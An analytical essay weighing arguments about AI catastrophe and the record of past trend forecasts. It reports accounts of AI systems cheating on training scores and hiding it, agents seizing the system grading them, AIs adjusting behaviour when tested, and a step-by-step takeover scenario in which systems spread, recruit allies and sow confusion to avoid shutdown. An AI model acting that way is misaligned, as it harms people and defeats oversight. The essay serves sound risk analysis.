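Arguments about catastrophe often focus on the first premise. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present the case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction. They argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. The last claim combines assumptions about access, safeguards and time.

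One example is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. This is good evidence that AI can pass through the human range quickly. But the rules of Go give both players equal access to the board, so skill alone decides who wins. A government in conflict with an AI would start with control of the army, the power stations and the courts, so greater skill might not be enough for the AI to win.

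### How many doublings fit into a response

Speed bears most directly on the fourth premise. Suppose institutions need 24 months to get from a clear warning to a working countermeasure. The table shows how many doublings fit into that time. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. The last column shows the horizon at which institutions would have to start responding to finish in time.

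| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth in 24 months | Horizon at which to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1 | 2-fold | 1,000 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11-fold | 186 hours |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | 102-fold | 20 hours |

If AI improves at the pace of Moore's law, institutions can wait to act until it is halfway to the dangerous level. At METR's latest pace, they have to start when it reaches 1% of that level, and Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, was already close to that in February. A legislature acting that early would have little evidence of harm, since the systems are assumed not to be dangerous yet, and opponents could fairly say that the alarm may be false.

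A faster response greatly reduces the number of doublings that occur before an institution acts. If doubling takes 3.6 months, an institution that needs six months to respond faces 1.7 doublings, about as many as one that needs a year faces if doubling takes seven months. Preparation can shorten the wait further, because a government that has already passed emergency powers and trained inspectors may need only days to use them. The 24 months are therefore partly a choice. The calculation also assumes that danger rises with the quantity on the chart, which the other three premises have to establish.

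Christiano's advice follows similar reasoning. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said in his third Toronto lecture that AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. He thinks "our brakes are not good enough" and that developers should probably slow down immediately until they have the means to slow down later.

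### Christiano's account of a takeover

In his second lecture, *Staying in control of self-improving AI*, on 10 November, Christiano explained why a takeover attempt might succeed. The night before, he had explained why an AI might attempt one. Developers reward models for high scores in training, and a model that learns to seek high scores may cheat and then hide the cheating. In July, OpenAI agents being tested attacked another company and took control of the system that was grading them.

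Christiano asks what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that he expects such systems might come to see people as their greatest obstacle. They would then prefer people to be distracted, or fewer people to be watching. In his introduction to the lectures, which he and Christiano published, Wiblin says the two main things missing in July were this view of people and the ambition to take over completely.

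In El Diario de Sonora's summary, the takeover then snowballs as AI systems gain control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies until they have displaced humanity. Wiblin lists the advantages Christiano thinks they would have: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. BetaKit reports that he called current systems adept at complex cyberattacks on businesses and governments. BetaKit attributes the other advantages to increasingly powerful AI, so the case for them depends more on the forecast.

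He also gave reasons why people might fail to shut the systems down. An AI system could play people with conflicting goals against one another. Gibbs reports him saying that if a government took drastic action, the system could spread so much confusion that an ordinary person would not know whether to blame AI or a government or company abusing it. Anyone who gave up AI while competitors kept it would also be at a disadvantage. Christiano is especially worried that the United States might not conclude that development is unsafe until an adversary has obtained the technology.

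The account does not need a single decisive weapon, and people have done most of what it describes before. Swindlers have taken over companies, and small groups have seized governments by dividing their opponents. The account's weakest step comes early, when an AI goes from cheating on a test to wanting to run the world. Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with Christiano, writes on thezvi that many people's views depend on whether this escalation would happen, and that he doubts they believe it would. He writes that it could stop if the AI gets its reward and loses interest in further control, if it decides the plan is too risky, or if people notice while they can still undo the damage.

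Christiano's side can answer that people might take the reward back, so a system that has cheated has a reason to keep them from interfering. How strong that reason is depends on how far ahead the system plans. A system that pursues only a high score on today's test gains nothing from controlling a government next year. Evidence about how long AI systems keep pursuing a goal, and whether they carry it from one task to another, would therefore be more useful for judging this step than a longer trend line.

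### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that does not require AI systems to turn against people. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour.

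Such a difference can go unnoticed for some time. Suppose AI does 1% of all research and its contribution grows tenfold a year, while the human contribution grows by 4%. Total research effort then rises by 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. The figures are invented, and the calculation rests on the assumptions that AI labour can stand in for human labour and that limited laboratories and computing power do not slow research. Economists dispute both assumptions for AI research, and research on materials or medicines depends even more on physical experiments.

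MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the compression by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

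Rapid technological change becomes dangerous when people and institutions don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In the United States, the advisory meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

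AI takeover is one of ten "grand challenges" on their list. The others include highly destructive technologies, the seizure of power by whoever controls the AI, the permanent entrenchment of one set of values, the treatment of digital minds, and competition for resources in space. Alignment would remove the danger of takeover but leave most of the others. Aligned superintelligence could help with some of them, but others may arrive before it does. Agreements to share power, for example, may be feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion begins.

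This account requires fewer assumptions about AI than Christiano's, since it needs only technology that advances faster than institutions can adapt. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because the challenges it describes may not become catastrophes. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that rapid progress would be worse than slow progress, and the same research that produces new weapons can produce new defences.

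They also expect progress to be fastest in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. The most dangerous attacks are then those that come from a fast field and can be stopped only by progress in a slow one. If AI finds flaws in software within hours, but a utility needs years to replace the equipment that runs it, faster research widens the gap between attack and defence. Where both attack and defence consist of software, the defenders speed up too.

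### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known opposing case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages, which are inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and diffusion, when people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. A capability trend describes the first stage. Diffusion takes much longer because firms have to redesign jobs, train staff, satisfy regulators and learn where the new tool fails.

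Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, once they had rebuilt their factories and reorganised production around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, and to spread most slowly where errors do the most harm. That would give institutions decades to adapt, even if the models improved much faster.

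Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that control vanishes as capability grows. However capable a system is, people have a great deal of say over what it has the power to affect. An organisation normally tries a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones, so a system that behaves badly should fail long before it runs anything important. Whatever a system's goals are, engineers can also limit its permissions, monitor its actions and install automatic cut-offs, and AI can improve these controls. Against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in defending the targets than in trying to build models that nobody can abuse, since the same request can be innocent or harmful depending on who makes it.

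This is a strong argument against forecasts of sudden economic change, but a weaker one against forecasts of digital harm, which needs little diffusion. An attacker with one capable model can reach any computer connected to the internet, whether or not its owner has ever used AI. AI companies are also the first to adopt their own models, and they use them on the systems that train and test the next ones. Christiano's snowball starts inside such a company, so decades of gradual adoption elsewhere offer no protection against it.

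The idea that AI must first prove itself in small matters has a further problem, which is that a good record on minor tasks may be poor evidence about major ones. Gibbs reports that Christiano said in his third lecture that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Limits on permissions are less vulnerable to this problem because they do not depend on the system's honesty. But the limits have to be secure, and competitors who grant their own systems wider permissions may get more work out of those systems.

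Slow diffusion still matters for the second premise, access to the means of causing harm. The fewer power grids, factories and weapons AI systems run, the fewer they can turn against people. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for physical damage than for damage to computers, at least until competition leads governments and companies to connect more physical systems to AI.

### Factories, experiments and shutdown

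Physical production is another obstacle. Data centres need electricity, spare parts, repairs and new chips. An AI that killed the people who provide them would soon stop running, unless it already had robots to replace them. This is a good reason to doubt extinction within a year or two, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover in Christiano's sense, in which AI systems make the decisions and nobody can stop them. After such a takeover, the AI systems could still rely on people to run the power stations, as dictators do.

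Experiments also take time. A new weapon or robot rarely works the first time, so it has to be tested however carefully it was designed. Christiano's answer, which Patel summarises, is that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of controlling it. This is easy to believe about hacking, which the system can practise on the data centre's own computers, but harder to believe about politics, which it could practise only in simulation.

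Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who used to worry about AI doom, expects security failures to give people many opportunities to learn, fight back and stop dangerous development. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he says that bad things can happen without causing extinction, and that if a company lost control of its AI, the president could destroy it with drone strikes. Shapira replies that he cannot see who at the AI companies would be holding a stop button.

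Korman's argument works best when a failure is visible and confined, as it would be in one data centre at a known location. It works less well if copies are running in many countries, or if hospitals and banks depend on the system that has to be switched off. The failure also has to happen early enough for people to learn from it and act. If the first unmistakable failure comes two doublings before AI becomes uncontrollable, people have 14 months to act if the doubling time is seven months, and just over seven months if it is 3.6 months.

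He adds that history is full of things that could have gone badly but didn't. This record is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would have survived an extinction to write about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine history sped up tenfold, with more than one nuclear close call a year on average, which corresponds to more than one a decade in real history. The long run without a nuclear war shows that people can handle such crises, but luck may have played a part.

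### What the experts disagree about

Arguments about AI risk differ mostly over these links between capability and harm. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort their premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions. They then compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments by different speakers.

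In 82% of these pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. On existential risk, they differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. A better measurement of today's time horizon would therefore leave most of the dispute unresolved.

One pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They agree on the present state of the technology, and both think extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree on questions such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

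LeCun gives three separate arguments for his optimistic conclusion. In one, personal AI assistants block manipulation by other AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy relies on a single argument with many premises. He argues that permanent control of a superintelligence would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and that an existential failure allows no second attempt. A critic has to refute all three of LeCun's arguments, but can seriously weaken Yampolskiy's by refuting one essential premise, for instance by arguing that most bugs do no harm and that several layers of defence can survive a flaw in one.

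Koçak and colleagues also found that 76% of the conclusions in their collection, across all topics, relied on at least one unstated premise. About a third of causal premises were unstated, compared with 9% of factual ones. A reader who checks only the stated facts in a warning or a reassurance is likely to miss the step from capability to harm.

The evidence comes from one podcast. Language models inferred the unstated premises, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. The study did not test whether any of the arguments is sound. Pessimists used an average of 5.85 premises and optimists 5.47, which could mean that the pessimists' case needs more steps or that they explained it more fully.

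### Multiplying the steps

Splitting the claim into steps exposes the hidden ones, and it also invites a calculation. Let A, B, C and D stand for harmful ends, access to means, failed safeguards and too little time. The probability that all four hold is

P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A, B) · P(D | A, B, C)

where the vertical bar means "given". In words: estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiply.

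People often multiply the probabilities of a forecast's premises without stating the assumption that the premises are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four premises a 50% chance and multiplies to get 6%. The 50% may come from uncertainty about what kind of world this is. Each premise might have an 80% chance in a careless world, where developers rush and security is weak, and a 20% chance in a careful one. If the two worlds are equally likely, each premise still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance that all four hold is 21%, more than three times the first answer. Once the first three premises have come true, the forecaster should be almost certain that the world is the careless one and should give the fourth a 79% chance.

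The number of steps can also distort the answer. Five steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 33%, and ten give 11%. A sceptic can therefore make almost any risk look small by adding steps and attaching a modest doubt to each. Splitting one step into two should leave the total unchanged, so an 80% step should become two steps of about 89% each.

An estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps covers only one route to an outcome, and there may be several. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. The combined chance is lower if the routes share a cause. Suppose all three require the same security failure, which has a 20% chance, and each then succeeds half the time, independently of the others. Each route still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 17.5%. The dangers that MacAskill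 and Moorhouse describe share a cause in this way, since many of them become urgent only if technological progress speeds up as they expect.

A single vivid story can make catastrophe seem too likely, which is the opposite effect to a long multiplication. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story more probable than its bare outline. A story with ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. But one implausible step in one story is not a reason to dismiss takeover altogether, since another route may avoid that step.

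Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, suggested a way around this in a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He argued that if an event is likely, it should not be hard to think of many different ways it might happen, much as a Monte Carlo simulation draws many random samples. His examples included threats with biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, robot armies, and offers of technology to countries that cooperate.

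The method gives a probability only if the sample also includes futures without a takeover. Someone who writes fifty takeover stories has shown that there are many routes to takeover, but not how likely any of them is. It would be fairer to start from an incident like the one in July, ask several people with different views to write down what they expect to happen next, and count how many of their stories end in takeover. Some would escalate as Christiano fears, and in others an engineer would notice something odd in the logs early on and cut the power.

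## Comparing the forecast with how earlier extrapolations turned out

There are no past AI takeovers to check a forecast against, but many extrapolations of other growth curves are old enough to compare with what happened. Those results are evidence about two parts of the argument: whether a trend will continue, and how well forecasters judge AI progress.

### Choosing past cases

Critics of extrapolation can cite a 1960 paper whose formula made world population infinite in November 2026, while defenders can cite Moore's law. Both cases are famous because of how they ended, so neither shows how often extrapolation works. Forecasts that were wrong by a factor of two are the best evidence of the usual size of an error, but people tend to forget them.

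It helps to set the rule for including cases before looking at the results. For example, a forecaster might include every question in one survey, or every technology with at least ten years of price data, and count all the hits and misses. The cases also have to resemble the forecast being tested, though most resemble only part of it.

| Past cases | Part of the AI argument they can test | What they leave open |
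|---|---|---|
| Prices of many technologies | A measured exponential trend continues for some years | Whether AI research done by AI would change the trend |
| World population | Growth is faster than exponential and feeds on itself | Whether AI would meet a limit as early as population did |
| Forecasts of AI test results | Forecasters judge the pace of AI correctly | Whether test results translate into power |
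| Forecasts of AI's social effects | Forecasters can get from capability to consequences | Whether the same holds for effects on a catastrophic scale |

### The population formula that ended in November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. With t as the calendar year, their formula was

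N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula gives the human population as 179 billion divided by roughly the number of years left until late 2026. It typically deviated from the data by about 7%. The paper's title gave the end date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The fit determined the date only to within five and a half years.

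Von Foerster and his colleagues also proposed a mechanism for hyperbolic growth. Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, which produces an S-curve. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might develop better technology and grow faster per head. If growth per head rises in proportion to the population, total growth rises with the square of the population, and the population follows a hyperbola. The argument for an intelligence explosion has the same form, with AI researchers in place of people.

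The formula even passed a test on past data. Its inventors calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the end date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The table compares the formula with rounded mid-year population figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
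| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 |

Sources disagree about when population growth departed from the forecast curve. Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the end date. But *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds a growing divergence from the late 1970s onward, and Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, say the growth rate peaked in 1970.

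These dates differ mainly because in the 1960s population grew faster than the formula predicted, so the total stayed above the curve for two decades after its growth rate had begun to fall. The formula is a hyperbola, so its growth rate keeps rising, from 1.8% a year in 1970 to 3.8% in 2000, while the actual rate fell from about 2% to about 1.3%. A forecaster who watched the growth rate could have seen the break some 20 years before one who watched the total. For AI, that is a reason to track the doubling time as well as whether the newest model lies above the trend line.

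Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, moved to cities and stayed in school longer. The larger population did bring better technology, as von Foerster and his colleagues had expected, but people stopped using it to raise larger families. Even in 1960, simple arithmetic could have shown that the formula would fail well before its end date. By 2007 it required growth of 5% a year, or 50 births for every 1,000 people even if nobody died. Hardly any country has ever had a higher birth rate.

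Later fits moved the end date. Johansen and Sornette arrived at 2052, give or take ten years, and Yakovenko at 2030. Yakovenko also finds that the hyperbola fits only from about 1700, when population growth became roughly four times as fast, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. What looked like a single law over two thousand years therefore covered at least two periods with different causes. Instead of infinite growth, Yakovenko forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This looks doubtful too, because the world had 8.06 billion people in 2023 and was adding about 70 million a year. At that rate, the population would pass his peak around the end of 2025.

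Such a curve is also least reliable near its end date, where it predicts the most extreme growth. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general growth equation by assuming that the feedback is weak. As the end date approaches, the feedback becomes strong and the approximation fails. The omitted terms would make growth even faster, so this failure does not imply a slowdown.

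A forecaster can often show that such a curve must fail well before its end date. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in *AI 2027*, the time left until the curve reaches infinity is always ten times the current doubling time. If developers need at least a month for each doubling, the curve must fail at least ten months before its end date.

A curve that fails before reaching infinity can still hold long enough to reach a dangerous level. Von Foerster's formula stayed within about 13% of the actual population for more than three decades, while that population nearly doubled. On the *AI 2027* curve, the doubling time doesn't fall to one month until the horizon reaches about two and a half working years. A forecaster who expects systems at that level to be dangerous doesn't need the curve to hold beyond that point.

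### How well trends in technology continued

A large collection of past forecasts can provide a typical error, which a single famous case can't. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested extrapolation on the price histories of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and beer. For each possible past date, they extrapolated from the previous few years and compared the forecast with what followed. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

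Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. In words: each year's cost is last year's cost, changed by the usual percentage and then by some luck. The luck stays in the price, since a factory that finds a cheaper process one year does not forget it the next. Ordinary trend lines assume instead that a price will return to the line after a good or bad year.

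To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes and multiplies it by τ. Apart from a small correction for estimating K, the variance of the error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years contribute τ · K². The τ² term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The same error recurs in every year of the forecast, so the total error grows in proportion to τ and contributes a variance of τ² · K²/m. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift contributes more than the shocks do.

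Solar panels, for example, cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is 0.82 · e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The variance is 0.15² · (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, so the standard deviation is 0.76. Two standard deviations either way multiply or divide the price by 4.6, which gives an interval of about $0.03 to $0.69.

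That interval is still too narrow, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond allow for this, the interval widens to between about 2 cents and $1.18. They estimate a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Forecast errors across the 53 technologies grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there is little evidence at that range. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless. Expert judgment has not always been more accurate than extrapolation. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

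Farmer and Lafond's data favour extrapolation because they dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize, that had not clearly improved. They chose these using each technology's full history, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen, so a technology that improved for a decade and then got worse could have been excluded. The data also concern costs, and nobody knows whether AI capabilities vary in the same way.

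With that caution, the formula gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in forecasts of METR's time horizon. If the horizon is equally likely to grow 3.3-fold or tenfold in any given year, K is about 0.55. With seven years of data, two standard deviations are then a factor of about three for a forecast one year ahead and about 16 for a forecast four years ahead. A factor of 16 is four doublings, which take 14 months at METR's fastest published pace and 28 months at its original one. So a forecast that the horizon will reach a certain length in four years could easily be wrong by one or two years even if the trend doesn't change, and seven yearly changes are too few to be confident of even that range.

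A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this method with Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production instead of time. The two methods' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. So even when two extrapolations of AI progress agree, both may miss the same unexpected change.

### Clock speed

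Farmer and Lafond's hardware data cover prices, so they leave out one of the best-known trends that ended, the growth in processor clock speed (the number of cycles a processor completes per second). Intel's leading processor ran at 25 megahertz in 1989, and by late 2004 the company sold one that ran at 3.8 gigahertz. Clock speed had doubled about every 26 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Another 20 years at that pace would have brought it to about 2,400 gigahertz, but in 2024 the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 gigahertz in short bursts.

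The number of transistors on a chip kept growing. A 2004 Pentium 4 had 125 million, and Apple's 2023 M3 Max had 92 billion, a doubling about every 25 months.

The two trends separated because of heat. When engineers made a transistor 30% smaller in each dimension, they could also lower its voltage by 30%. Twice as many transistors then fitted into the same area and switched about 40% faster, and the chip got no hotter. By the mid-2000s, engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further, because transistors would have leaked too much current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors and speeding them up by the same amounts would have doubled the heat from every square millimetre. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them for more processor cores, which help only if programmers can divide the work between them.

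For fifteen years, the two quantities followed nearly the same curve before they separated. Measures of AI may separate in the same way. The time horizon on well-defined programming tasks could keep doubling while research judgment or reliability stalls, or the reverse. A longer record of clock speeds would not have helped anyone in 2003 foresee the limit, but engineers who followed the supply voltage could see it coming.

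### Forecasts of the next year in AI

On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra made one of the clearest short-term forecasts. Extending the trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR's suite included 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

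By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if it could still be measured. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, applied to 12 hours in February, gives about 96 hours at the end of December, which is four times her original median and well above her 80th percentile. This miss shows that raising the trend a little was not enough. It doesn't show that she is a poor judge of uncertainty, because a forecaster should expect one result in five to land above an 80th percentile.

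Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had erred in the opposite direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalls having thought it plausible that progress would be fast enough for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR's later estimate of its horizon was 3.6 hours. Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would fully automate its own research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He now expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years.

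Opus 4.6 came half a year after GPT-5. Doubling every 170 days would have brought the horizon to about 7.5 hours, while METR estimated 12. Greenblatt's revised forecast may not have been wrong, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, but METR's figure for November also points to a faster pace. He first expected too much progress and then seems to have overcorrected. His case and Cotra's both suggest that one surprising model is a reason to move a forecast part of the way towards the pace it implies, and that a surprise in the opposite direction may follow within months.

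### How AI 2027 did in its first year

The *AI 2027* scenario allows a broader test because it gives figures for many quantities. Its timeline was also close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began, according to AXRP's interview with Lifland.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the measurable quantities went at about 65% of the predicted pace, so what took two months in the scenario took about three in reality. The results varied widely.

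| Quantity | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against the model's own curve | Pace of 1 | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the curve first published | Pace of 1 | 0.66 |

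The time horizon was thus on schedule compared with the model's curve, but a third too slow compared with the misdrawn graph that went with it. The overall 65% also depends on how the project combined its results. It averaged over categories because seven of its 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders also wrote the scenario, and most of the qualitative predictions they mark as on pace leave more room for judgment than the quantitative ones.

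Even at 65% of the scenario's pace, its transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The grading ends with 2025, so it doesn't cover the faster progress that METR measured in 2026.

### What larger groups of forecasters got wrong

Individual forecasters may be lucky, and the best known are often the ones who were right. Surveys avoid this problem because they keep everyone's answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish about AI.

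| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

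SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the group's forecast was too high, and flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the error. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Even a perfect programmer who had never seen the tests might therefore have scored only about 84%.

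Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a year of test results gave little reason to prefer either group's view of the next decade. Cotra, who came third, reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

Earlier forecasters had underestimated AI by more. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records on other questions. By mid-2025, AI scores on three benchmarks had reached levels that both groups had thought unlikely, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

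| Benchmark | Probability experts gave the result | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters' general skill did not keep them from underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Three benchmarks are a small sample, and the results on all three had the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. They are still a reason not to dismiss fast AI progress on the grounds that skilled forecasters once thought it improbable.

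### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Ray Kurzweil is one of the few people who made many predictions about computing for specific years decades ago. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 as correct or essentially correct.

Independent ratings of Kurzweil's predictions were much less favourable than his own. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge the predictions for 2009, and they rated somewhat under half as true or mostly true. When he did the same with the predictions for 2019, volunteers rated more than half as false. Some of the difference comes from vague wording, which lets a sympathetic reader count a prediction as true.

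The longer forecasts did worse, which is consistent with Farmer and Lafond's formula. But many of the predictions were also about what people would do with computers, which can't be inferred from a growth curve for computing power. Kurzweil expected, for example, that by 2009 people would dictate most text to speech-recognition software. The software existed by then, but most people still typed.

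### Short trends, long trends and social effects

The recent trend is a reasonable starting point for forecasting a measured quantity about a year ahead. AI forecasters have predicted both too much and too little progress, most often too little on benchmarks, and an error of a factor of two or three in the time horizon is normal. This record gives good support to the claim that AI systems will complete considerably longer programming tasks a year from now.

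A forecast several years ahead needs more than a good fit. Christiano's four-year extrapolation at least depends less on the drift than a 20-year forecast from the same data would. But the main charts of population and clock speed showed little warning before the trends broke, although limits were visible in birth rates for population and in voltage for clock speed. A forecaster who relies on accelerating growth should therefore name the month in which the curve first requires something impossible, such as a model that trains in an hour, and check whether the curve reaches the dangerous level before then.

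Forecasts of social effects have the worst record, with errors in both directions. Respondents to the survey for 2025 predicted about half the actual AI revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, correctly anticipated much about the technology. But *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author's admiring account on Astral Codex Ten, acknowledges that the rise in AI-generated propaganda Kokotajlo expected did not happen.

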